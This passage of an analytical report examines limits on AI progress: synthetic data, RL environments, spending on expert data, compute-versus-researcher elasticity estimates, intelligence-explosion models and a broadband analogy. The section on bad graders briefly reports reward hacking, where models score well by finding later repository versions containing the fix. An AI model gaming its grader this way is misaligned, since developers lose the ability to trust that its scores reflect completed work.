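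The best-known objection to synthetic training data is "model collapse", which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described in "The Curse of Recursion" (2023). They found that when models are trained on the output of earlier models, their writing gradually becomes more uniform, less realistic and less like the original human text.

This happens because rare things disappear from the training data. Suppose a fact appears in one sentence out of a thousand, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a thousand sentences. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact. In that case, a second model trained only on those sentences couldn't learn it, and neither could any model after that.

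Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in "Is Model Collapse Inevitable?" (2024) that the experiments had discarded the human text at each step. When they kept it and added the synthetic text to it, their models did not collapse. This is a good reply because labs have good reason to keep their human text. Kim's experiments also support it. A model with 300 million parameters generated text, and a new model of the same size, trained on a mixture of that text and the original text, predicted human text better than the first model did.

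Even if synthetic text doesn't cause collapse, each token may improve a model less than a human-written one would. Some studies that Villalobos and colleagues cite found that models improve more slowly with scale when they train on synthetic data. A model also can't learn facts about the world from another model that hasn't learned them. In Kim's experiment, synthetic text helped the new model learn more from the same 200 million tokens, but there is presumably a limit to how much a model can learn from them.

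### Tasks with answers that a computer can check

Synthetic data works much better when something other than the model can check it. A program can run code against tests or compare a mathematical answer with the correct one. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever worked in the best ones. The grader's scores give the model new information, so it can become better than its human examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way, by playing against itself.

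For language models, a task needs an "environment" in which the model can act, such as a copy of a code repository or a simulated spreadsheet program. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and companies that build environments. They report that a model learns nothing from a task if it always succeeds or always fails, because training works by comparing better attempts with worse ones. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time.

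A lab can make up for a harder task by using more compute to run more attempts, but only if the model sometimes succeeds. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. If it succeeds 0.1% of the time, the chance is only 6%, and the lab would need about 1,300 attempts to get back to 73%.

Bad graders also ruin tasks. The interviewees' main worry was reward hacking, where the model finds a way to score well without doing the task, for instance by looking up later versions of a repository that already contain the fix. Graders can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI checked 138 problems in a well-known coding benchmark, chosen because models often failed them, and found serious flaws in 59.4%, with many of the tests making this mistake. If a lab trains on tasks like these, more compute strengthens the wrong behaviour.

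Reinforcement learning has helped least where success is hard to define. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI's o1 improved most over the model it was built from in subjects with checkable answers. Even in programming, tests can confirm that code works but not that it is well designed.

Programming also has an unusually complete public record. Programmers have published huge amounts of code on GitHub, along with discussions of what went wrong and how they fixed it. 虎嗅 points out that most professions have nothing like this. Petroleum engineering, for example, has plenty of textbooks but few public records of how an engineer combines well data, old files and specialist software to decide what to do next.

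### What labs pay for

Labs are now paying experts for training data that the internet lacks. Figures for this spending are rough and partly overlap. The industry-wide estimate comes from *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 feature that warns there are no good statistics. The two figures for Anthropic's spending on environments come from Barber and Denain, who cite a news report, and from *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the investment firm Wing VC. Mercor and Handshake recruit lawyers, doctors and other specialists to write and grade tasks. Their revenue figures come from two articles in The Information, *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* and another on Handshake. The Chinese figure is from Forbes, as reported in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, and the compute figure is from Epoch AI.

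| What the money is for | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| All labs' training data | 2025 | over $10 billion |
| Anthropic's environments, amount discussed | year from September 2025 | over $1 billion |
| Anthropic's environments, Wing VC's estimate | a year, around 2025 | tens of millions of dollars |
| Mercor's revenue | first half of 2026 | $614 million |
| Handshake's revenue from AI training | annualised, 2026 | nearly $1 billion |
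| Six largest Chinese labs' payments to US data firms | a year | about $500 million |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure | third quarter of 2026 | nearly $10 billion |

The two figures for Anthropic's environments differ by a factor of ten or more. Both may be right, because one was a plan for the following year and the other describes 2025 contracts that Wing VC expected to grow.

Spending on training data is rising fast, but it is still small compared with spending on compute. Anthropic spent about as much on compute in one quarter as the whole industry reportedly spent on training data in 2025. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues expected that labs would start spending more on data than on compute if data became the bottleneck, but that hasn't happened.

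This is fairly good evidence that data isn't the main limit yet, although a lab that can't find good tasks to buy will spend little on them, however much it wants them. Barber and Denain's interviewees described such a problem. One founder said it wasn't hard to find experts, but that keeping quality high while producing more tasks was "the number one bottleneck". (Some of the interviewees sell environments, so they have an interest in calling them scarce.)

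Buyers in China seem to have run into the same trouble. Suppliers can charge 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of how a user worked through a task, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a professional job. But 虎嗅 reported in November 2026 that labs had begun to measure what they gained from these purchases and had blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be very poor. The shortage was of good data, since bad data was apparently easy to buy.

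### How many tasks more compute would need

Mechanize, a company that sells RL environments, argues in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that labs should pay more for each task because they spend so much compute on it. In its example, a model makes 64 attempts at a task, each using 500,000 tokens, which costs $480 at $15 per million tokens. If the lab uses the task in five training runs, the compute costs $2,400. Barber and Denain found that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A lab's own cost per token is probably well below $15 per million, so Mechanize may overstate the cost of compute.

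By Mechanize's figures, a lab that wanted to spend $10 billion on compute for reinforcement learning would need about 4.2 million tasks. At $200 to $2,000 each, these would cost between $800 million and $8.3 billion. The lab could afford that, but finding enough people to write and check that many good tasks would be much harder. If each task used a quarter of the compute Mechanize assumes, the lab would need four times as many tasks.

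Models can write some of the tasks themselves, and Handshake is developing automatic graders so that it can rely less on human experts. But one researcher at a lab complained to Barber and Denain about sellers who used AI to produce simulated websites that were too buggy to use.

### Is data a fixed stock?

Researchers disagree about how much of a data shortage better methods can make up for. Cunningham and colleagues cite Ho and others who think most improvements in training have had the same effect as multiplying the data, in which case data should not become a bottleneck. But if Millidge is right that most of the improvement came from better data, progress depends on someone continuing to find or make better data.

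The stock of human text is close to fixed, but the experiments on repetition and ensembling show that labs can use compute to get several times as much out of it, although each further gain takes more compute than the last. Dario Amodei said in 2023 that there was a 10% chance that a lack of data would stop AI systems from scaling, and nothing since then suggests that he was far too optimistic.

Whether training data becomes the limit probably depends on the subject. In mathematics and programming, labs can turn compute into useful data on a large scale because a computer can check the answers. In much of law, management and medicine, an expert has to judge the work, or people have to wait months to see how a decision turned out. More chips can produce more attempts at these tasks, but they don't speed up the expert reviews or the outcomes needed to judge them.

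## Can better research make up for scarce computing power?

A lab that can't get more chips can hire more researchers, or run AI systems that do researchers' work, and have them look for methods that need less compute. This helps only if they can find and check those methods without using many chips. A lab with all the chips it wanted might instead run short of good ideas to test on them.

Both problems depend on the elasticity of substitution between chips and researchers. The first attempt to estimate it for frontier labs produced two opposite results.

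### What the elasticity of substitution implies

Let *C* be a lab's compute for experiments and *L* its research labour, human or automated, with both equal to 1 at the start. If the two inputs have equal weight, economists often write research effort as

(½*C*^*r* + ½*L*^*r*)^(1/*r*), with *r* = 1 − 1/σ,

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. Doubling both inputs always doubles research effort. (At σ = 1 the formula breaks down, and √(*C* × *L*) takes its place.)

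Suppose the lab's compute stays at 1 while its research labour rises to 10. If σ is 0.5, then *r* is −1 and research effort is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8.

| Elasticity (σ) | 10× the labour | 100× the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08× | 1.08× | 1.08× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 6.0× | 32× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3× | 30× | no ceiling |

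If the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power (σ) is below 1, adding labour cannot raise research effort above 2^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)). At an elasticity of 0.1, the lab reaches this limit almost immediately, and most of the new researchers have no computing power for their experiments.

If chips and researchers are complements (an elasticity of substitution, σ, below 1), there is a ceiling on how much adding researchers can speed up software progress, but that ceiling can be very high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson calculates that with σ at about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold, enough to make ten years of progress in four months.

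Because the weights are equal, the table also applies in reverse. A lab that gets ten times the chips but no more researchers gains 1.8× at an elasticity of 0.5 and 4.3× at an elasticity of 2.

### Two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, gathered 27 yearly observations from DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, spanning 2014 to 2024. For each lab and year, they estimated headcount, wages, research compute and the cost of renting the chips the lab was probably using.

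Whitfill and Wu then looked at how labs responded to prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, so a lab minimizing its costs would have used more compute per researcher. The elasticity measures how much more. At an elasticity of 2, a 1% fall in the relative price of compute leads to about 2% more compute per researcher. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would make compute and researchers very good substitutes.

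Their second model counts experiments instead of raw compute. It assumes that researchers have to test ideas at close to the size of the lab's largest models, so each test takes more compute as those models grow. The number of tests is therefore proportional to the lab's research compute divided by its training compute. With this model, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative in this theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

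An invented example shows how one history can produce both answers. Over some period, the price of compute halves relative to wages, and the lab's main training run grows tenfold. Each researcher still runs one large experiment a year, but each experiment now takes ten times the compute. Compute per researcher therefore rises tenfold while its relative price halves, which implies an elasticity of ln 10 ÷ ln 2, or 3.3. If we count experiments instead of compute, the relative price of each one rises fivefold and the number per researcher stays the same, so the elasticity is zero.

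Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the models. They have better data for the first, but adding training compute to the equation completely changed the estimate, which shouldn't have happened if the first model were correct.

A low elasticity between researchers and raw compute is also hard to reconcile with history. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown 4× to 5× a year since 2010 and that staff at the leading labs has recently grown 2× to 3× a year. A decade of growth at the middle of both ranges would have raised compute per employee more than 300-fold. At an elasticity of 0.5, starting from a balanced mix, another 10% of compute would then have added about 0.03% to research effort, so buying it would have made little sense. The second model avoids this problem because the number of large experiments per researcher need not have grown.

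### How reliable are the estimates?

The key quantity in the second model is the number of large experiments a lab can run, which Whitfill and Wu had to assume. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every lab in every year. As a result, the number of large experiments never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

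The one-third ratio came from a news report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI used reported figures of $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. It couldn't tell how OpenAI had separated the two, so it combined them and estimated the cost of the final training runs itself. By that estimate, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on compute for the rest of its research and development as it did for the final runs.

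The estimates depend on changes over time, so the size of the ratio wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant. But the ratio may well have changed as labs grew from small research groups into large companies.

The first estimate also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the dividing line of 1, when Whitfill and Wu used a different calculation. With equal weights, the ceiling at 0.89 would still be more than 300-fold, so labour could replace a lot of compute. The second estimate stayed near or below zero in all their checks.

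Both estimates assume that labs choose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute, but a lab can't choose freely when it can't rent all the chips it wants, as in 2026. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job adverts and salary websites.

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. The two models differ mainly on whether researchers need more compute for experiments as training runs grow, and the team says this is still unclear.

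### How labs divide their compute

The way OpenAI divided its compute in 2024 suggests that experiments are very valuable to a frontier lab. Its largest final training run that year was probably for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour per chip. Even at the top of all three ranges, it would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute.

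That total comes from documents OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so it includes projections for the last quarter. Not all of the rest went to tests of new ideas. But a company that could replace most experiments with careful thought would presumably have spent much less on them. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI projected that its spending on research compute would rise to about $9 billion in 2025.

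Google's researchers have had bitter disputes over compute. In 2024 the company paid $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, an AI researcher who had left to found a startup. Hindustan Times reported that less than two years later he told one of his teams that Google had cut their compute in favour of another project, and that he soon left for OpenAI. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, has complained that long-term research gets too little compute.

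At $2 an hour, $2.7 billion would rent about 150,000 H100s for a year. Google evidently thought Shazeer and his work were worth that much, which is hard to explain if only compute matters. But his departure suggests that a researcher of his standing also needs a lot of compute to do what he wants, although he may have had other reasons to leave.

Such disputes cast doubt on the assumption that labs allocate compute efficiently. They don't prove that Google has too few chips, because people in any company will argue over a shared budget. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal process to move compute to projects he considers important. He may be right about those projects, but an economist can't infer an experiment's value from a budget set this way.

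Talent seemed scarcer than compute in Georgetown's 2023 survey, but the survey covered AI researchers in general, so it is weak evidence of what limits the few hundred or few thousand people who work on the largest models.

### AI researchers on a fixed number of chips

AI systems could increase research labour far faster than hiring can. Some researchers expect a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI methods, the improved methods produce AI systems that are better at research, and progress keeps accelerating without new chips.

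Whitfill and Wu work out what an intelligence explosion would require once AI can fully replace human researchers. If the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power is above 1, an explosion could happen as long as new ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If it is below 1, research effort eventually reaches a ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next one easier. But if discoveries did that, a fixed team of human researchers would also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

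Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close the industry is to this kind of acceleration. Historically, multiplying a model's training compute by about 2.7 has added about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that better methods would add as much if they raised efficiency by the same factor. They also assume that efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year, so each doubling of research inputs has doubled efficiency. To keep progress accelerating, each extra point on the index would then have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

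The best figure Cunningham and colleagues have is a productivity gain of about 9% for each point a model improves. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive, and Claude models had gained 16 points since February 2025 (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Even if it were accurate, research output would rise less than fourfold if researchers coded faster but then had to wait for chips. The gain per point has probably been rising, however, so the result doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

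They also warn that rapid early progress could stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts the compute needed for that process to zero, the total falls only by half. The need for human judgement or a shortage of good data could hold research back in much the same way.

Automated researchers also need chips. OpenAI says the share of its research compute used to run its own models as coding assistants grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. If the share started at 0.1%, for example, it would have reached 10%. Unless OpenAI added enough new chips, that growth would have left fewer for experiments or training.

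*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this use of chips. In the model, AI can improve by becoming capable of more research tasks or by doing the same tasks with less compute. Progress keeps accelerating only if both happen fast enough.

Suppose a lab has 1,000 human researchers, and its chips can run AI systems that do the work of another 1,000. The lab's research effort can't exceed that of 2,000 people, however many tasks the AI can perform, because the same chips have to cover all of them. Efficiency gains raise this limit. At Tadepalli's baseline rate of about 2.5× a year, the chips would do the work of 2,500 researchers after one year and 6,300 after two.

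Tasks that only humans can do set the other limit. With Tadepalli's baseline elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, a lab that has automated half its research tasks can get at most 5.9 times what its human staff would achieve alone, even with unlimited chips. At 90% automation, the limit is about 370 times.

In Tadepalli's baseline, each doubling of total research effort to date makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the factor of 2 needed for progress to keep accelerating. Capability exceeds its own threshold by a wider margin. But the data are so uncertain that both exceed their thresholds in only 49% of simulations. Tadepalli cautions that this 49% isn't the probability of an explosion. The simulations combine weak estimates from different periods, and nearly half of the uncertainty comes from efficiency growth alone.

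The model also leaves out compute for experiments, which Tadepalli acknowledges is one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, projects that the leading lab will use 5% to 10% of its compute to run its AI researchers and 35% for their experiments. If that is roughly right, the model covers the smaller part of the compute that automated research would need.

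Better methods might also let labs run more experiments on the same chips. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in a 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation, that algorithmic improvements have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could keep getting faster without new hardware. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, large experiments don't speed up this way. If a new method lets a lab match last year's model with a tenth of the compute, the lab can repeat last year's tests ten times as often. But it will also use the method in its next big training run, and a test at a tenth of that run's size takes as many chips as before. More efficient methods therefore help with experiments only if researchers can learn what they need from models well below the current frontier.

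### Would ideas run short if chips were plentiful?

Hassabis's complaint about long-term research suggests that Google, at least, has more ideas than it has the compute to test. A lab with many more chips could work through a backlog like that, and new ideas seem to be getting harder to find.

Suppose, as Cunningham and colleagues do, that research effort and the efficiency of methods have both been tripling every year. In the simplest model that fits this, efficiency is proportional to total research effort so far. The table shows what would happen if effort stopped growing, with and without a one-time tenfold increase in chips. At an elasticity of 0.5, the extra chips raise research effort 1.8-fold.

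| | Gain in efficiency, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort keeps tripling | 3× | 3× | 3× |
| Effort stops growing | 2.1× | 1.5× | 1.3× |
| Effort stops growing after a tenfold increase in chips | 3.0× | 1.7× | 1.4× |

So ten times the chips would keep methods improving at their old pace for only one year. The boost would be larger at a higher elasticity, but would still fade unless the lab kept adding chips or researchers. This calculation covers only the discovery of better methods. The lab could also use the new chips for larger training runs, which would improve its models directly.

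Other models simply assume how much adding chips would help. For example, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that four times the research compute doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability. Ten times the compute would then make progress about 3.2 times as fast, the same as the table's result for an elasticity of 1.

A test with AI agents gives some direct evidence that researchers can run out of ideas before they run out of chips. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors achieved each further 1% improvement for about $2,500 of labour. Experiments on such a small model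 need little computing power, so a shortage of chips can't easily explain why the agents stalled. The agents' result comes from a single run, though, and newer models may do better.

Some kinds of improvement also have a fixed limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's arithmetic capacity, researchers can make it at most twice as fast on that chip. Researchers who reach such limits have to look for new methods, which are harder to test with little computing power.

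### Are small experiments enough?

How well researchers can make up for a shortage of chips depends largely on whether small experiments predict the results of large ones. If every test had to be full-size, OpenAI's other research compute in 2024 would have been enough for only nine attempts at that year's models, compared with 9,000 if tests at a thousandth of the size were just as informative.

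In Whitfill and Wu's second model, learning to extrapolate from experiments one-tenth the size helps a researcher as much as having ten times the compute. They assume this skill stays constant, so their estimate can't show whether better researchers, human or automated, would need fewer chips. If AI systems turn out to be much better than people at using small experiments to predict the results of large ones, a lab could do far more research with the chips it has.

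Researchers can also discover an important method on very little hardware. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the Transformer in "Attention Is All You Need" (2017), and trained their larger model in three and a half days on eight GPUs. A university group could have afforded that final run, though not necessarily the failed attempts that came before it. The Transformer already translated well at that size, but most of its advantage over older designs appeared only in much larger models.

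On the other side, Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, summarises research by a University of Chicago team as showing, roughly, that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. If so, a lab with few chips would miss the best ideas and find mostly minor ones. But the Transformer shows that finding a method can take far less compute than proving its value, and a lab needs that proof before it risks hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run.

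Small tests have also misled researchers. Kaplan's 2020 advice on how large to make a model was wrong partly because it came from small models. A lab could reject a good method for a similar reason. In a hypothetical case, a method is 10% less efficient than the usual one at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but its relative efficiency improves by 30% with every tenfold increase in compute. A lab that tests it only at 10¹⁹ FLOP will discard it, even though it would be 5.6 times as efficient as the usual method at 10²⁶ FLOP.

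A more careful lab could test the method at 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP, measure relative efficiencies of 0.69, 0.90 and 1.17, and extend the trend. Even if the true improvement were anywhere between 20% and 40% per tenfold increase in computing power, the method would be 3 to 9 times as efficient at 10²⁶ FLOP, so the lab would be right to pursue it. Better research replaces chips here because the lab can decide using three small tests instead of one enormous one.

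Extrapolating from small experiments fails if the trend changes at larger scale, or if a problem appears only in large models. Some training runs become unstable only above a certain size, and no series of small tests would reveal that. The lab then has to pay for a large experiment, however good its researchers are. Small experiments are therefore probably enough to discard most bad ideas and find many good ones, but a lab still needs some large experiments before it can safely combine the remaining ideas in a frontier model.

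### An experiment that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill argue in "The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments" (2025) that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which a lab gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of research labour and compute. The lab could make this cheaper by varying the number of AI agents each team can use instead of the number of people.

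If a lab gave some teams four times the labour, some four times the compute, and some both, the formula predicts that the teams given both would produce four times the research effort, whatever the elasticity. Four times the labour alone would produce 1.08 times the effort at an elasticity of 0.1, 1.6 times at 0.5 and 2.25 times at 2. These differences are large enough to detect if the lab has enough teams and can measure their progress reliably.

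But this test wouldn't distinguish between Whitfill and Wu's two models. The size of the lab's frontier model would hardly change during the test, so raw compute and the number of large experiments would rise together. The lab would have to repeat the test after its models had grown, or vary the size of the experiments directly.

For the second approach, the lab could give ten similar teams $20 million of compute each and ask them to find a more efficient training method. Five teams would be limited to experiments of 10²² FLOP each, and the other five to experiments of 10²⁴. At $2 an hour for an H100 running at 30% of its peak speed, $20 million would pay for about a thousand runs at the lower limit or ten at the higher one. The lab would then use each team's best method in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and compare the resulting models.

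If the teams limited to small runs did as well as the others, well-designed small experiments could replace a great deal of compute. If they did much worse, even though their methods had looked just as good in small tests, the lab would know it needs large experiments. The ten final runs would cost about $190 million, bringing the total to about $390 million. That is less than 1% of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI committed to spend on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. But ten teams is a small sample, and a method that wins at 10²⁵ FLOP could still fail at 10²⁷.

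Labs could partly answer this from their own records, which should show how often ideas that worked in small tests failed in larger ones. They could publish only the failure rate at each test size, which would reveal little about the ideas but would show outsiders how much of a lab's compute its researchers could do without.

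## Did broadband unlock the internet, and would abundant computing power do the same for AI?

People who expect a wave of new AI products once chips are plentiful often compare AI today with the internet of the 1990s. Internet connections were then so slow and expensive that companies had to design their products around those limits. YouTube and Netflix's streaming service appeared after bandwidth became cheap. Cheap computing power might likewise allow AI products that nobody can afford to run now.

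Investors and consultants make this comparison most often. The venture-capital firm Madrona gives the strongest version in *From Scarcity To Abundance*. It argues that the telecoms crash left behind a huge stock of fibre-optic cable, which buyers got for almost nothing, and that Google, YouTube, Netflix and Spotify could not have covered their costs at 1999 prices. Honovich, in *What Dot.Com Bandwidth Taught Me About the AI Token Cost Panic*, recalls that a line carrying 1.5 megabits per second (Mbps) cost about $1,000 a month in the late 1990s. A home connection more than 600 times faster now costs about $60 a month, so the price per Mbps has fallen almost 11,000-fold. Candelon and colleagues also cited the move from dial-up to fibre in their 2024 forecast of plentiful computing power, and concluded that what companies did with it would depend on imagination.

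In his 2025 blog post *Abundant Intelligence*, Altman makes a similar promise, though he doesn't mention broadband. He writes that 10 gigawatts of compute might let AI find a cure for cancer or give every student on earth a personal tutor, and that a world short of compute would have to choose between them. He wants OpenAI to be able to build a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. That is 52 gigawatts a year, nearly as much as all the world's data centres drew on average in 2025.

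### From busy signals to online video

The shortage of computing power that AI companies had in 2026 was much like one that America Online (AOL) had in the 1990s. Michael Parekh, who covered internet companies for Goldman Sachs in the 1990s, makes this comparison. In December 1996 AOL replaced its hourly charges with a flat $19.95 a month. Members then stayed connected much longer, each tying up one of AOL's modems, so many others got a busy signal when they dialled in.

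Even a member who got through had a slow connection. At 56 kilobits per second, the top speed of a dial-up modem, a four-megabyte song took almost ten minutes to download and a 700-megabyte film took 28 hours.

Telecoms companies meanwhile laid far more long-distance fibre than anyone needed. Many believed a claim, associated with the telecoms company WorldCom, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Andrew Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman, researchers at AT&T, found that traffic was roughly doubling each year. Engineers had also learned to send many colours of light down a single fibre, so each cable could carry far more than its builders had planned. By common estimates, less than a tenth of the new long-distance fibre in the United States carried any traffic in the early 2000s, and the rest was known as "dark fibre". Global Crossing and WorldCom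 both went bankrupt in 2002.

The table shows what American websites paid for bandwidth and the share of American adults with broadband at home. The prices come from William Norton, who tracked them for years, and the broadband figures come from Pew Research Center surveys.

| Year | Wholesale price per Mbps, per month | Adults with home broadband |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $675 | 3% |
| 2003 | $120 | 16% |
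| 2005 | $75 | 30% |
| 2006 | $50 | 42% |
| 2007 | $25 | 47% |
| 2010 | $5 | 66% |

Cheap bandwidth was necessary for a free video site. YouTube started in 2005, and Netflix began streaming in January 2007. By July 2006, YouTube's visitors were watching 100 million videos a day. If each video lasted three minutes and ran at 300 kilobits per second, sending a year's worth would have cost about $38 million at 2006 prices. At Norton's 1998 price of $1,200 per Mbps, it would have cost about $900 million, more than half of what Google paid for YouTube in October 2006. Actual costs would have been higher at either price, because a site has to pay for enough capacity to cover its busiest hours.

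Dark fibre was only part of the reason, though. It ran between cities, and most homes still used dial-up modems. Wholesale prices fell by more than 80% between 2000 and 2003, but the long-distance glut had moved the bottleneck to local networks, and few Americans could watch online video until cable and telephone companies had upgraded those networks.

Madrona also overstates how much of the internet had to wait for broadband. Google was founded in 1998 and served pages of text that loaded quickly over a modem, and Amazon and eBay are older. Streaming needed very good compression as well as cheap bandwidth, although Madrona says cheap bandwidth made clever compression pointless. An uncompressed high-definition film needs about 1,200 Mbps, while Netflix recommends a connection of 5 Mbps. If AI follows the same path, methods that save compute will still be valuable when chips are plentiful.

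### South Korea had broadband first

If bandwidth was the only thing missing, a country that got it early should have had the new services early too. South Korean companies began selling broadband in 1998 and 1999, and by the end of 2002 about 70% of the country's households had it. The United States took roughly another decade to reach that share.

New services did appear in South Korea. Online games became a mass pastime, and cable channels broadcast professional StarCraft matches. Cyworld, a social network founded in 1999, was very popular years before Facebook, and broadcasters were putting programmes online by the early 2000s. But gaming also owed a lot to the country's thousands of internet cafés, where teenagers could play without owning a good computer.

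Video sharing didn't come much earlier to South Korea than to America. Pandora TV, a Korean site, opened in October 2004, only a few months before YouTube's founders registered their site's name. Korean households had already had the bandwidth for years, so something else must have held video sharing back. Cheap digital cameras, phones that could record video, and a browser plug-in that played video without extra software all became common at around the same time in both countries.

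Early broadband also didn't give Korean companies a lasting lead. Cyworld tried to enter the American market in 2006 and failed, and YouTube later became the most popular video service in South Korea. That may have more to do with the size of the English-speaking market than with bandwidth. Still, the Korean case suggests that broadband made some services arrive several years earlier and made little difference to others, and it would have been hard to predict which.

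### What economists found

Nina Czernich and colleagues made one of the best-known estimates of broadband's economic effect in "Broadband Infrastructure and Economic Growth" (2011), which studied 25 rich countries from 1996 to 2007. Economic growth may itself lead countries to buy more broadband, so the team predicted each country's broadband use from the telephone and cable-television networks it already had, since most broadband ran over those wires. They found that 10 more broadband subscriptions per 100 people raised annual growth in income per person by 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points.

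That estimate seems too large. Rich countries averaged about 20 broadband subscriptions per 100 people by the end of 2007. Taken literally, the estimate means that broadband was adding 1.8 to 3 percentage points a year to growth, when income per person in these countries was growing by only about 2% a year. The method may also attribute to broadband the effects of other advantages that countries with good telephone networks had.

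Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen studied the arrival of undersea internet cables in Africa in "The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa" (2019). They compared people living very close to the land network with those living further away, before and after a cable reached the coast. In three sets of surveys covering 12 countries, employment rose 3% to 13% more in the connected places. New firms and skilled jobs accounted for much of the gain. But the economist David Roodman re-examined the data in 2024 and attributed most of the results to errors in locating the survey sites, a change of satellites in the night-light data, and a definition of "connected" narrower than the data could support.

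Even if both studies are right, they are weak evidence about the effects of abundant compute. They measure what happens when people get fast internet for the first time, whereas a glut of chips would mostly give more AI to people who already have it. A closer comparison would be the gain from upgrading a 10 Mbps connection to 100 Mbps, which is probably much smaller.

### How chips differ from fibre

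**Chips become outdated much faster than fibre.** Fibre laid in 1999 still works, and its owners have multiplied its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. A company that bought dark fibre in 2002 could wait five years for customers and lose little. AI hardware becomes about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so after a chip had sat unused for five years, new chips would do more than five times as much work with the same electricity.

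Some of what AI companies are building does last. In the electricity section's example of a $30 billion, one-gigawatt site, a third of the money went on the building and its equipment. Grid connections and chip factories also remain useful for many years. If an AI crash left later companies a bargain, it would probably be these long-lived assets, plus a few years of very cheap chip time.

**Each extra use of AI adds to the provider's cost.** Lennart Heim explains in Scientific American that Google can charge a flat rate for its office software because a heavy user costs it little more than a light one, which isn't true of AI. The internet of the 1990s was closer to AI in this respect, since AOL's flat rate broke down for much the same reason. YouTube also paid for every video, but only about a tenth of a cent by the estimate above.

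For short answers from a small model, compute is already about as cheap as bandwidth was when online video took off. According to OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), its small model GPT-5.6 Luna cost $1.20 per million output tokens after a price cut in July 2026. At that price, a 500-token answer costs 0.06 cents, less than it cost to send a short video in 2006. The larger Terra model costs ten times as much.

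Agents, by contrast, cost too much for a company to offer them free to hundreds of millions of people and fund them with adverts, the way YouTube funded its videos. If an agent reads 450,000 tokens and writes 50,000 to finish a task, each attempt costs 15 cents with Luna or $1.50 with Terra at list prices, and the agent may need several.

More compute can improve an AI product itself, whereas faster connections delivered the same film sooner or in sharper detail. A developer with more chips can train a better model or run an existing one for longer on a problem. This is the main reason to think the broadband comparison is too pessimistic about AI, even though the returns to extra compute diminish.

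Madrona suggests that users with cheap compute could run a model many times and pick the best answer. This works well when a computer can check the answers. If a model solves a programming problem 20% of the time, ten attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one correct solution, which automatic tests can find. For a legal brief, a lawyer has to read all ten drafts to find the best one.

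### Would cheaper tokens raise spending?

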